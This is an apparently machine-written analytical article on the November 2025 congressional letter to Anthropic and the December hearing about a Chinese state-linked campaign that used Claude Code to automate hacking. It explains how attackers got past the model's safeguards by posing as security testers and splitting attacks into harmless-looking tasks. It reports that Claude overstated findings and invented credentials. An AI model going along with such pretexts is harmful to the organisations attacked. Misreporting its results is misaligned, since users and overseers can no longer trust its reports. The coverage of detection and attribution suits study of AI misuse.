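# The House Homeland Security Committee's November 2025 letter to Anthropic and the hearing that followed

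## What the letter said and what it asked for

On 26 November 2025 three Republican members of the US House of Representatives wrote to Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asking him to testify about a hacking campaign. Anthropic had reported on 13 November that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used an Anthropic product to automate most of the campaign. Andrew Garbarino of New York, chairman of the House Committee on Homeland Security, signed the letter with Andy Ogles of Tennessee and Josh Brecheen of Oklahoma, who chair two of the committee's subcommittees. The three-page letter, which the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) published the same day, invited Amodei to a joint hearing of those two subcommittees on 17 December.

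The product was Claude Code, which lets Anthropic's AI model, Claude, write and run computer code. It can work as an agent, which means it uses software tools to take a series of actions towards a goal with only occasional human input. Developers often connect these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking an AI model to outside software. A programmer might connect tools that search the web or retrieve data, but the attackers connected network scanners and password crackers.

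Anthropic disclosed the campaign on 13 November 2025 in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. It had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and attributed it "with high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly thirty organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Over ten days, Anthropic banned accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

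The House Homeland Security Committee oversees the Department of Homeland Security. House Rule X, which divides subjects among committees, gives it jurisdiction over "overall homeland security policy" and the department's work on cybersecurity. The committee's draft *Authorization and Oversight Plan of the Committee on Homeland Security* for the 2025–26 Congress reproduces that list. Ogles's Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection oversees the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the department that helps defend civilian federal networks and coordinates the protection of critical infrastructure. Brecheen's Subcommittee on Oversight, Investigations, and Accountability looks for waste and mismanagement in the department, and its part of the plan also covers Chinese theft of American technology.

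### The text of the letter

The chairmen began with the committee's wider inquiry into how AI, quantum computing and very large cloud services are changing both cyber defence and the methods of state-backed hackers. In the second sentence, they cited Anthropic's disclosure as a reason for urgency. They asked Amodei to appear at 10 a.m. on 17 December and to confirm by 3 December, which gave him a week to answer and three weeks to prepare. They sent copies to Bennie Thompson, Eric Swalwell and Shri Thanedar, the senior Democrats on the committee and the two subcommittees, none of whom signed.

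Much of the rest of the letter summarizes Anthropic's findings. The attackers had built a framework around Claude Code that split each intrusion into small technical tasks, each of which looked harmless on its own. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and people stepped in for the main decisions. The chairmen also repeated Anthropic's caveat that Claude had sometimes overstated its progress or invented credentials.

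The summary is mostly faithful, but small changes make the attack sound more certain or more capable than it does in the thirteen-page full report that Anthropic (2025) released under the same title. Anthropic called the attack "what we believe is" the first documented cyberattack carried out largely without human intervention at scale, while the chairmen wrote that the company had "concluded" this. Anthropic wrote that Claude "frequently" overstated its findings, and the chairmen mentioned "instances". They left out the company's remark that such errors remain an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. They also attributed the view that the campaign was "a significant inflection point in adversary tradecraft" to the report and to press coverage. The phrase "inflection point" is not in the full report. It comes from Anthropic's shorter post, where it refers to AI models in general having become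 useful for cybersecurity.

After the summary, the chairmen argued that the campaign matters for homeland security because it shows what a well-resourced state-backed group can do with commercially available American AI, "even when providers maintain strong safeguards and respond rapidly to signs of misuse". They expected AI agents to speed up espionage, let a group attack by several routes at once and reduce the resources that a long campaign needs. They also brought up cloud companies, because similar techniques could target those companies' systems or run inside them.

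In the clause about strong safeguards, the chairmen concede a lot before a hearing. By Anthropic's own account, the attackers got past Claude's training by posing as employees of legitimate security firms doing defensive testing, so a committee might have wanted to find out how strong the safeguards were. The chairmen instead assumed they were strong and treated the campaign as evidence that even good safeguards are not enough. The letter also has a clause "recognizing the central role Anthropic plays in detecting and disrupting this activity", but it does not commend Anthropic for disclosing the campaign, although CyberScoop's *Congress calls on Anthropic CEO to testify on Chinese Claude espionage campaign* reported that it did.

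The letter's argument ends with what the chairmen called the "dual-use balance". A dual-use technology serves both harmful and legitimate purposes. The chairmen wrote that AI attracts attackers because it can automate analysis, coordinate at scale and execute quickly, and that defenders need the same abilities to detect and withstand attacks. They said Congress had to understand this balance before it could weigh policy. Anthropic had already made nearly the same argument to defend its decision to keep developing such models, saying that the abilities the attackers exploited also make Claude "crucial for cyber defense".

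### An invitation, not a subpoena

The letter's only practical instruction is for Amodei's staff to contact a named committee aide about scheduling. It contains no numbered questions, demands for documents or requests for written answers. Members questioned the witnesses at the hearing and in writing afterwards. Written questions are a standing procedure under the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Rules of the Committee on Homeland Security for the 119th Congress* (2025), under which members may have ten business days to submit further questions for the hearing record.

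This makes the letter an ordinary invitation. House committees usually send each witness they have chosen a letter giving the subject, date, time and place of the hearing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015). Most people accept because testifying lets them give their views on a public question. If someone refuses, a committee can issue a subpoena, a formal order to appear or to produce documents, though committees seldom do so outside investigations. House Rule XI lets a committee "require, by subpoena or otherwise, the attendance and testimony" of the witnesses it considers necessary, as quoted in the law firm Covington's guide, *Congressional Investigations and the Rules of the 119th Congress* (2025).

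Unlike a letter requesting testimony, a subpoena legally obliges its recipient to comply unless a valid privilege or other legal justification excuses them, as Garvey (2021) explained in testimony for the Congressional Research Service. Garvey added that without some means of enforcement, even a subpoena would be only a "formalized request". The committee's rules allowed Garbarino, as chairman, to issue a subpoena without a vote, provided he first notified the senior Democrat. He did not issue one, and the letter does not suggest that he might. Amodei could therefore decline or offer someone else, and Anthropic sent Logan Graham, the head of its Frontier Red Team, which studies the risks of advanced models. The House Committee on Homeland Security's press release, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), had allowed for a substitute by referring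 to testimony from "representatives" of each company, although the letters themselves were addressed to the three chief executives by name.

Other letters from Congress demanded specific information. On 2 December Senators Hassan and Ernst (2025), a Democrat and a Republican, wrote about the same campaign to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. They asked six numbered questions and requested answers by 9 January 2026. They wanted to know when Anthropic had told the government, which agencies were investigating, whether the hackers had targeted US agencies or contractors, and whether Cairncross's office knew of similar cases. Garbarino himself wrote a more searching letter the following April. He and John Moolenaar, chairman of the House select committee on China, asked Airbnb and the software company Anysphere how they used Chinese AI models,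 why they had chosen them and what communications they had had with the suppliers, according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). They also asked for the employees responsible for those decisions to take part in person.

Readers must therefore infer what the committee wanted from Amodei. The chairmen emphasised tasks that "appeared routine in isolation", which raises the question of how a company can detect misuse when no single request looks harmful. Their account of the ten-day response raises the question of when Anthropic warned the victims and the government, and their caveat about invented credentials is relevant to how far an attacker can rely on an agent. The passage on dual use suggests an interest in what AI can do for defenders. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack*, the first report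 of the letters, lawmakers wanted to hear how state hackers could use other AI tools for similar attacks and how organisations could use AI to protect themselves.

Garbarino described his purpose as education. The day before the hearing, he told an audience in Washington that members had to understand "what we're dealing with here" and that the subject therefore needed more attention, as quoted in The Record's *House Homeland Security chairman keeps attention on cyber issues* (2025). An open invitation to an expert serves that purpose well enough, but it is a weaker way to establish facts that only the company has.

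### One incident, three technologies

The chairmen sent two companion letters on the same day, to Thomas Kurian of Google Cloud and Eddy Zervigon of Quantum Xchange. All three letters contain the same summary of Anthropic's report, the same argument about homeland security and the same closing paragraphs. They differ in their openings, where Kurian's and Zervigon's letters explain how the campaign related to their businesses and list the subjects on which the committee wanted their "insight". Amodei's letter has no such list, so Anthropic received the least specific request.

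In the letter to Kurian, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) said that hackers might adapt AI-assisted operations to break into or exploit the cloud systems that government and business depend on. The chairmen asked for his views on securing very large cloud environments, building AI into their defences and limiting large-scale misuse of cloud resources. The last topic covers attacks launched from the cloud as well as attacks on it, because hackers can rent computing power like any other customer.

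The letter to Zervigon is about encryption. Zervigon (2025) told the subcommittees in *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* that his company, founded in 2018, sells products to protect data "today and into the post-quantum future". A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break much of the encryption now in use, and post-quantum cryptography is designed to withstand such a machine. The danger starts before the machine exists, because a spy can copy encrypted files now and read them later. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) called this "harvest-now, decrypt-later" and warned that hackers who use AI to break into networks today might combine the two methods. The chairmen wanted Zervigon's advice on fitting quantum-resistant products into existing systems, on preparing federal and commercial networks, and on "cryptographic agility", the ability to replace one encryption method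 with another without rebuilding the systems around it.

Anthropic's report doesn't mention quantum computers, and the chairmen claimed only that adversaries "may seek" to pair AI with quantum computing. The link to cloud computing is closer, since companies develop and run AI models on cloud infrastructure, but it also concerns what similar attacks could do in future.

The hearing's breadth probably came more from the committee's existing plans than from the campaign. The committee's draft oversight plan, due under House rules by 1 March 2025, already assigned the government's preparations for the effect of quantum computing and AI on cybersecurity to Ogles's subcommittee, and the department's management of cloud computing to Brecheen's. Anthropic's disclosure gave the two chairmen a reason to take up these subjects together and a deadline for doing so.

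Ogles opened the hearing by explaining why it would consider AI, cloud services and quantum computing together (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). He argued that AI speeds up attacks, cloud services gather data, access and computing power into shared environments where a mistake does more damage, and quantum computing threatens the encryption that protects all of it. He named China as the country best placed to exploit the three, because its government can quickly adapt commercial innovations for state use. This is a coherent account of the long-term threat, but combining the topics meant that one session of five-minute questioning had to cover three technologies as well as the Anthropic case.

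### Garbarino's case for defending with AI

Garbarino's October op-ed for CyberScoop, *Government and Industry Must Work Together to Secure America’s Cyber Future* (2025), called for closer partnership between government and business against state-backed hackers. It appeared two weeks before Anthropic's disclosure. Discussing the disclosed campaign on Bloomberg television in the week of 21 November, he said that hackers had used AI for years, but "this was the most aggressive use". He said that private companies control 85 percent of the country's critical infrastructure and could not hold off such attacks by "human intervention and defense alone". If the attackers were going to use AI, he concluded, the defenders should too. The House Committee on Homeland Security excerpted the interview in *Chairman Garbarino Warns America’s Cyber Borders Are “New Battlefield” in Bloomberg Interview* (2025).

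When the letters went out, he repeated the point to Axios, saying the country could not answer "machine-speed cyber aggression" from China "with human response times alone". He still held this view in June 2026, after Anthropic had shown the committee its newer model Mythos finding and fixing a weakness in a bank's systems. "We need to be able to defend at computer speed," he said (House Committee on Homeland Security, *We Need to Be Able to Defend At Computer Speed*, 2026).

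The reasoning is sound about speed, since a team of analysts cannot keep up with software that makes several requests a second. But Anthropic also reported that GTG-1002 had relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source hacking tools, and defenders can make some of those less effective by fixing known weaknesses in advance, at human speed. Companies that sell AI for defence, including Anthropic and Google, also stand to benefit from the argument.

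### Two slips in the framing

The committee's press release wrongly identifies Anthropic as the target, summarising the incident as an autonomous attack by a Chinese state-backed hacker "against the U.S. company". The hackers misused Anthropic's product against some thirty other organisations, and Graham told the subcommittees under oath that nobody had infiltrated Anthropic itself. The letters do not contain this mistake. The release also attributes the passages on quantum decryption to "the letters", but the chairmen included them only in their letter to Zervigon, not in the one to Amodei.

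The letter is also weakly sourced. Of its twelve footnotes, the first cites Anthropic's report, the second cites a *Wall Street Journal* article of the same date, and the other ten read "Id at 1", legal shorthand for a source already cited. The chairmen cited no finding by CISA, the FBI or any other agency, and no outside researcher, for the claims that China was responsible, that the break-ins succeeded or that Claude did most of the work. Those claims all came from Anthropic, which made the product the hackers had used and alone held the full records of that use. By the time the letter went out, CyberScoop reported, some security experts were asking Anthropic for more technical detail, and others doubted that the hackers had needed as little human skill as the company described.

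## How autonomous the attack was: Anthropic's account and its critics

Within days, security researchers were arguing over Anthropic's claim that an AI agent had done most of the hacking. They often confused what happened in this campaign with what AI agents can do in general. Anthropic could have exaggerated Claude's part and still be right that such attacks are now possible. The public evidence about what agents can do is also much stronger than that about what Claude did for GTG-1002.

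### Anthropic's account

Anthropic confirmed only "a handful of successful intrusions" among the roughly thirty targets. It named no victims and gave no exact count. The operators had deceived Claude about the purpose of the work. They used their framework to pass tasks to several copies of Claude, collect the results and move from one stage to the next. Anthropic divided the campaign into six phases.

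| Phase | Claude's part | The operators' part |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the organisations and started the framework |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped networks and listed services, on several targets at once | Gave general direction |
| Finding weaknesses | Looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them and tested it | Approved the move to active exploitation |
| Using stolen credentials | Collected credentials and tried them on other systems | Reviewed the credentials and authorised their use |
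| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Made the final choice of data to take |
| Documentation | Kept records of the attack throughout | Could use the records to resume work or hand it over |

Claude had the most freedom in the fifth phase. At one technology company, it queried databases, picked out proprietary information and ranked it without detailed instructions. It also kept track of its work over several days, so the operators did not have to work out where they had stopped. In its shorter post, Anthropic estimated that people made "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign", where "campaign" apparently means an attack on a single target.

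Anthropic inferred from the pattern of Claude's traffic that Claude was acting independently. At the peak, requests arrived several times a second, too fast for a person to have typed or approved each one. Claude also read far more data than it wrote, which suggested to the company that Claude was analysing stolen files itself rather than explaining them to someone.

This tempo is good evidence that nobody supervised every step, but weaker evidence about who planned the steps, because an ordinary scanning program also sends many requests a second once a person has started it. Anthropic went further and wrote that the tempo "proves the use of an autonomous model rather than interactive assistance".

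On 14 November Anthropic corrected the post's description of that tempo from "thousands of requests per second" to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", a rate perhaps a thousand times lower. The full report already gave the lower rate, so the mistake probably arose in summarising it. The full report also states as fact that a Chinese state-sponsored group ran the operation, whereas the post presents this as the company's assessment.

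### What the 80 to 90 percent might measure

Anthropic did not define its best-known figure, the 80 to 90 percent share of work it attributed to Claude. The full report applies the figure to "tactical work", while the post applies it to "the campaign". The full report also puts the human share at 10 to 20 percent of "total effort". These are different totals, since choosing targets and building the framework count toward a campaign's total effort, but most people would not call them tactical work.

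An example in the full report shows how much Claude's share of the work depends on how that share is defined. In one intrusion, from the first scan of the target to the exploration of its internal systems, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in. If the two shorter times belong together and the two longer times do too, the person contributed 3 or 4 percent of the combined time. A similar example about copying a database, with two to six hours of machine work and five to twenty minutes of review, gives 4 or 5 percent. Measured by time, Claude's share would be about 95 percent, higher than Anthropic's figure.

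Counting steps gives a different answer. The first example lists fourteen actions by Claude and two by the operator, so the operator's share is 12.5 percent. The database example lists nine and two, so the share is about 18 percent. Both fall within Anthropic's range of 10 to 20 percent, but that may be chance, since the lists are illustrations and Anthropic did not say that it counted steps.

Neither method accounts for how much a step matters. Approving the break-in took minutes, but the attack stopped until someone did it. Machine time can also overstate Claude's contribution by including time spent waiting for a conventional scanner or password cracker to finish.

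Another problem with the estimate of human effort is that Anthropic could see only what people did through Claude. If the operators wrote parts of the framework by hand or checked results on their own machines, that work would not appear in the company's records. They probably had a lot to check. Anthropic wrote that Claude overstated its findings and invented credentials, so the attackers had to validate "all claimed results" carefully. Either they did this within the few minutes of review shown in the examples, which seems quick, or the examples leave it out.

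### The critics' case

The most damaging complaint was that outsiders could not check Anthropic's account. Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, which reports on hacking groups usually include. These are traces, such as internet addresses, domain names and file fingerprints, that other organisations can look for in their own networks. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a security specialist, who writes as djnn, complaining that the report also failed to explain which tools the hackers used, what kind of information they took or how a defender might recognise an AI agent. In the BBC's *AI firm claims Chinese spies used its tech to automate cyber attacks*, Martin Zugec of the security firm Bitdefender said the report made "bold, speculative claims" without verifiable evidence.

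Other companies had published more. In October 2025 the security firm Volexity released indicators and its assessment that a hacking group, believed to be linked to China, was using language models. It also cautioned that no single piece of evidence could prove such use, The Stack reported.

Anthropic said in its original report that it had shared information with the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations. This could help the victims, but it doesn't let independent researchers test the claims. In June 2026, Anthropic employees Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) added some detail in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, which matched the campaign to 30 techniques across 13 of the 14 broad categories in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking methods. The techniques describe the kinds of thing GTG-1002 did, but they still don't give defenders anything specific to search for on a network.

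Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, doubted Anthropic's 90 percent figure because it is hard to link the stages of a complex attack without a person validating the results. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, she called the operation "a hybrid model". Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many of the details plausible but thought the account was probably overstated. Anthropic's only published basis for the figure is a sentence that cites "operational tempo, request volumes, and activity patterns" without giving a calculation.

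Several critics pointed to the human preparation. James Corera of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute accepted that hackers could now hand over large parts of their work to AI, but said "human orchestration still anchors key elements" (*Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack*, The Star, 2025, reprinted from the *New York Times*). Anthropic's account fits this view better than its headline does, since people chose the targets, built the framework and controlled the main decisions. Even the House Committee on Homeland Security called the attack "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous" in its press release headline, which is a fair description of what Anthropic reported.

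Others saw little new in the methods. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote that the attackers "aren't inventing something new here", as quoted in *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*. Anthropic had already conceded this and drew a more worrying conclusion, that if a group can get into large organisations by having an AI model operate common tools, less skilled groups can do the same. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, similarly told Live Science that the attacks were "trivial and not scary" but that the largely self-driven orchestration was scary. If the dispute is about autonomy, Anthropic and Wilkes have the stronger argument, because the use of old tools does not show whether a person or an AI model was operating them.

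The low success rate is also weak evidence against Anthropic's account. An agent can work independently and still fail often, and nobody in the debate offered a success rate for comparable campaigns run by people. *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* argued that a few break-ins among dozens of attempts undercut the claim of a dangerous new capability. Anthropic emphasized the kind of victim, saying this was the first documented case of an AI agent getting into confirmed high-value targets, including government agencies.

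Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, asked why AI models would give attackers "90% of what they want" when legitimate users have to put up with flattery, obstruction and invented answers. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* repeated his question and added that software that let AI agents run more than 150 security tools already existed, but still needed a lot of human intervention and expertise. Anthropic reported that the model gave the attackers invented answers too, which only partly answers Tentler's question.

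### Motives and denials

Some critics thought Anthropic had a reason to exaggerate. After Senator Chris Murphy responded to the report by calling for tougher regulation, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were playing him. According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, he was accusing companies like Anthropic of using fear to win strict rules that would disadvantage openly released models. Meta had released such models, so LeCun's employer had an interest too. A simpler possible motive is publicity, since a story about a very capable attacker also advertises Anthropic's product. The cybersecurity researcher Daniel Card called the report "a marketing stunt", according to heise online.

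A motive to exaggerate justifies asking for evidence, but it does not show that the account is false. Anthropic also hurt its own image by disclosing that attackers had got past its safeguards and that its model had fabricated results.

The Chinese embassy in Washington told reporters that China was not involved. On 14 November, foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said he was not familiar with the report, objected to "accusations made without evidence" and said China opposed hacking, The Star reported. Governments routinely deny espionage, so these denials carry little weight. But Lin's complaint about evidence was accurate as far as the public record went, because Anthropic had not explained how it linked the operators to the Chinese state.

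### What would settle the dispute

Anthropic could answer much of the criticism by defining "tactical work" and sharing a complete, time-stamped log of one successful intrusion. The log would have to distinguish between human instructions, Claude's choices and actions carried out by conventional tools. CISA or an outside security firm could examine it confidentially and publish its conclusions without naming the victim.

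The victims' own records would help less. They could confirm a break-in and its speed, but a server records the same command whether a person or a model chose it. The framework's code would be more useful, because it would show how much of the sequence the attackers had fixed in advance. Even with the code, nobody could measure the hours the operators worked without Claude. An independent reviewer could therefore establish whether Claude was choosing its own next steps, but probably not whether it did 70 or 90 percent of the work in the whole campaign.

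### Whether such attacks are now feasible

The best independent evidence comes from a study of penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents test a large university's computer science networks of about 8,000 machines. A witness cited the study at the December hearing. The researchers scored each participant on the difficulty and seriousness of the weaknesses they found, and compared the professionals' work with the first ten hours of work by their own agent, ARTEMIS.

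The stronger of two versions of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Nine of its eleven findings (82 percent) were valid. The weaker version also submitted eleven findings, but only 55 percent were valid, and it beat half of the professionals. The weaker version cost $18 an hour, while the stronger one cost $59, about as much as a human tester.

The study partly answers Tentler. ARTEMIS is a framework in which a supervising model gives tasks to other models and a separate component checks their findings. OpenAI's GPT-5 beat five of the ten professionals when it ran in ARTEMIS, but only two when it ran in OpenAI's own coding tool. Claude Code refused the work. A skilled group that builds its own framework, as Anthropic said GTG-1002 did, can therefore get much more out of a model than an ordinary user does. This also means that the group's engineering deserves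 some of the credit for the 80 to 90 percent of the work that Anthropic attributed to Claude.

ARTEMIS made mistakes like those described in Anthropic's report. It reported logging in with default passwords when the site had sent it back to the login page. It also had trouble using graphical interfaces and missed a serious flaw that 80 percent of the professionals found.

The conditions were easier than those of a real attack because Lin and colleagues gave every participant a student-level account, and the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. The sample was also too small for firm statistical conclusions. The study shows that an agent could find and exploit weaknesses in a real network in 2025, but not that it could do so while defenders were trying to stop it.

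Evidence from actual attacks came in 2026, mostly from Anthropic again, and suggests that the campaign was unusual for its time. Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Only 54, or 6.5 percent, had used AI to move from one system to another inside a victim's network. Most had used it for preparation, such as writing malware. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 on Anthropic's own risk scale, although dozens of medium-risk accounts had used a comparable number of techniques. The researchers attributed the difference to how the group had connected the stages of an attack.

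Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reported that the method had spread to criminals, lone activists and other state-linked groups. In one case, suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group broke into a software provider and took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 corporate customers' systems, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of the work. In another case, a group whose methods matched Russian state espionage had agents check whether security products were detecting its malware and rewrite the malware until the products no longer detected it.

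Anthropic warned that it had picked the most notable cases, so they do not show how common such attacks are. The report includes indicators of compromise for several of the groups, which addresses one of the complaints of 2025. Part of the report is also supported by Microsoft, which had described in July 2026 how the Russian-linked group stole data and delivered malware through hotel Wi-Fi. Anthropic does not say that Microsoft confirmed how much of the work AI had done. Across the operations in the report, people still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data, much as they had in Anthropic's account of GTG-1002.

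## What the hearing brought out about the attack

Axios noted when the letters went out that the hearing would be the first time an Anthropic executive had appeared before Congress to discuss the campaign. The hearing took place on 17 December 2025, after a month in which critics had asked the company for evidence. Logan Graham, the executive Anthropic sent, gave the subcommittees several useful new facts, but members followed up on few of them, partly because they also had to cover encryption, cloud computing, data centres and immigration.

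### The witnesses and the format

The House Homeland Security Committee published the final witness list two days before the hearing, in *Subcommittee Chairmen Ogles, Brecheen Announce Hearing With Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange* (2025). It gave no reason for Amodei's absence, and no member asked about it there. Royal Hansen, who runs privacy, safety and security engineering at Google, came in place of Thomas Kurian. Eddy Zervigon of Quantum Xchange came himself. The committee also added Michael Coates, a former corporate security chief who now invests in cybersecurity start-ups.

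Graham was well placed to discuss where the technology was heading, but less so to discuss the investigation or Anthropic's dealings with government agencies. His team tests what AI models can do in hacking and biology and how well they act on their own, and it has tracked their hacking abilities since late 2022. In its letter, the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) had credited a different group, Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team, with identifying the campaign.

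House rules require outside witnesses to declare related public funding. On his *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form*, Graham declared that Anthropic had received no federal grants or contracts on the hearing's subject. He also listed two unpaid, voluntary agreements to have models tested before release, one with the UK AI Security Institute and one with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

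Ogles presided. The witnesses took an oath and gave five-minute statements, with a break for votes, and members then had five minutes each for questions. The official transcript lists thirteen members as present, eight of whom asked questions. Garbarino, who had signed the letter first, is not listed, although two witnesses greeted him by name. Eric Swalwell, the senior Democrat on the cybersecurity subcommittee, is listed but did not speak. The session lasted about two and a half hours and ended with an informal conversation between Ogles and the witnesses.

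### What Graham added to Anthropic's report

In his prepared statement, Graham gave a new measure of Claude's contribution, Anthropic's "preliminary estimate" that the attackers had used Claude to do the work of a ten-person team managed by one human operator. By that count, Claude did the work of ten out of eleven people, or 91 percent, which is close to the 80 to 90 percent in Anthropic's report. This is not independent confirmation, because Graham offered the percentage as an example of the same estimate. He did not say how skilled the ten people would be or how long they would have needed.

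He also partly defined the percentage. In writing, he described it as the share of the campaign's tasks that Claude automated, and said that in the remaining tasks people had directed Claude or reviewed its output. That suggests Anthropic counted tasks, not hours. But in his spoken statement he applied the figure to "the work that previously required humans to do", which is a different total.

Graham was more careful than the members about how independently Claude had acted. Brecheen said in his opening that the attack showed such campaigns could now run with "little to no human interaction". Graham wrote that this one "still fundamentally required a human operator at various decision points". Five days later the committee's majority published its own account, *Homeland Republicans Examine Ways to Combat Emerging Cyber Threats* (2025), which quoted Brecheen's claim but left out Graham's qualification.

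Graham's most valuable addition was the reasoning behind the attribution to China, which Anthropic had not explained in November. He gave several grounds:

- technical evidence from the network the operators had used to hide their location and reach Claude;
- a choice of targets that matched known targets of the Chinese Communist Party;
- working hours that followed the Chinese working day, including lunch breaks;
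- time off on Chinese national holidays.

The working hours are weak evidence on their own, because several other countries share China's time zone and a careful group could keep Chinese hours on purpose. The holidays point to China more specifically, but China had no public holiday between the Dragon Boat break, which ended on 2 June 2025, and National Day on 1 October, by which time Anthropic had shut the campaign down. The holiday pattern probably comes from a record of the operators' activity that covers a longer period than the attacks, perhaps from earlier use of the same accounts.

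The attackers' working hours and holidays can at most show where they worked, not who employed them. The case for state sponsorship therefore depends on the network and the targets, and Graham described neither in enough detail for an outsider to judge. His explanation makes the attribution more credible than it was in November, but the attribution is still Anthropic's own assessment.

He said Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first offensive activity it could confirm. The response took another ten days, so the operation may have lasted up to 24 days, although the company was banning accounts during the last ten. That is a long time for an agent that, in Anthropic's example, could get from a first scan to a target's internal systems within four hours.

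Graham also said that Anthropic had collected technical indicators of the attacks and taken steps to share them with partners, including other leading AI developers with which it has agreements to exchange information about threats. So Anthropic did have the indicators that critics said were missing from its report, but chose to share them privately. Other AI companies could use them to look for the same group on their own services.

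### Whether it was an early warning

Ogles asked Graham whether the incident was an early warning of what AI systems would do. He compared the situation to the nuclear arms race, but said he saw no equivalent point at which both sides had enough. Graham agreed that it was a "change point" and said it was the clearest evidence yet that sophisticated state hackers would seek out and use these models. He added that later models might be good enough to invent new methods of attack.

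Graham also said it was the first time such state groups had used AI models in this way. That is true of an operation this autonomous, but not of state hackers' use of AI in general. Hansen had already told the subcommittees that government-backed groups were using generative AI for research, troubleshooting and writing. He also said that over the past year Google had found malware that uses a language model during an attack to write malicious scripts or disguise its own code.

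Google's findings support Graham's view of the trend with evidence from a second company, though they do not cover what Claude did for GTG-1002. They also describe an early stage of the development, which Hansen called "nascent". He told the members that attackers were "deploying" such malware, but he had written in his prepared statement that they were "experimenting" with it.

### Why detection took two weeks

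Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, questioned Anthropic's own performance most directly, asking why the company had taken about two weeks to notice the attack and how it could detect the next one faster. Graham replied that Anthropic had eventually detected and disrupted it. He blamed the delay on a private network that hid where the operations came from, and on the split tasks and false pretext that Anthropic had already described. He added in writing that the attackers had used many accounts, each running separate copies of Claude on parts of attacks against different targets. A check that looked at one account at a time would have missed the pattern.

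Magaziner interrupted to put this in lay terms, suggesting that the hackers had asked for help protecting themselves and the model had shown them where to attack. He thought such a request should raise "an instant flag". Graham agreed that this was part of what had happened and called it one of the key issues in cybersecurity, but Magaziner moved on to regulation before Graham could elaborate. An instant flag would be hard to use because security staff ask for this kind of help every day. Anthropic has to work out whether the person asking has permission to test the system, and it can rarely tell from the request alone.

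Graham did not get to the second half of Magaziner's question when he spoke. He had written that Anthropic had since improved its cyber classifiers, which are automated filters that look for signs of hacking, and was building prototypes of systems to catch autonomous attacks early. He gave no target for how quickly they should work.

LaCasse reports in *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing* that Graham also said Anthropic would have flagged the activity earlier if its systems had recognised that the users were in China. The official transcript does not include this remark; in it, he said only that the network made the operations hard to trace.

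Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, asked whether a person or software had found the attack. Graham said both had, with automated measures raising the alarm and people then investigating. According to his prepared statement, Anthropic uses classifiers and YARA rules, and one of these systems set off the investigation. YARA rules search for known patterns and are common in malware detection.

Luttrell saw a problem with AI removing people from the work, and asked what happens when it takes a person to discover an attack. Graham said he was "enormously optimistic" about using AI for detection, which did not answer the question. Hansen pointed out that Google had used earlier forms of AI to protect Gmail, its app store and the Chrome browser for almost a decade, with no people involved. Google's experience with automated defence does not show that software can reliably tell an authorised security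 test from an attack.

Luttrell also said that AI had reduced "hundreds of attackers" to two or three. Anthropic had estimated a much smaller reduction, with one operator directing the work of ten, but no witness corrected him.

### What the government could see

Two Republicans asked about the Department of Homeland Security, the committee's main responsibility, and Graham could not answer either of them. Brecheen asked which part of the department had worked with Anthropic so that he could thank its staff. Graham said he was not an expert on the department's components and offered to follow up, but the printed record contains no later answer.

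Dale Strong of Alabama asked what the department and CISA can see when someone misuses an AI tool for hacking. Graham said he was "not familiar" with that, then talked about the need for companies and government to share information.

These answers did not make clear whether CISA learned of the campaign from Anthropic while it was under way, from another agency or from the November report. Graham had written that Anthropic "coordinated with authorities", but he named no agency and gave no date. His lack of knowledge does not show that the company left CISA out, since a researcher who tests models may not handle such contacts. Nobody from CISA testified, so the subcommittees could not ask the agency at the hearing. Bennie Thompson, the full committee's senior Democrat, wrote in his statement for the record that he hoped CISA officials would appear soon.

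### Whether the United States was a target

Several speakers described the campaign as an attack on the United States. Magaziner called it the first known AI-powered cyberattack "against our country" and said it had hit American organisations. Ogles called it an intentional attack to undermine the country. In his prepared statement, Coates cited Anthropic's report when he described an attack on "multiple targets across the United States".

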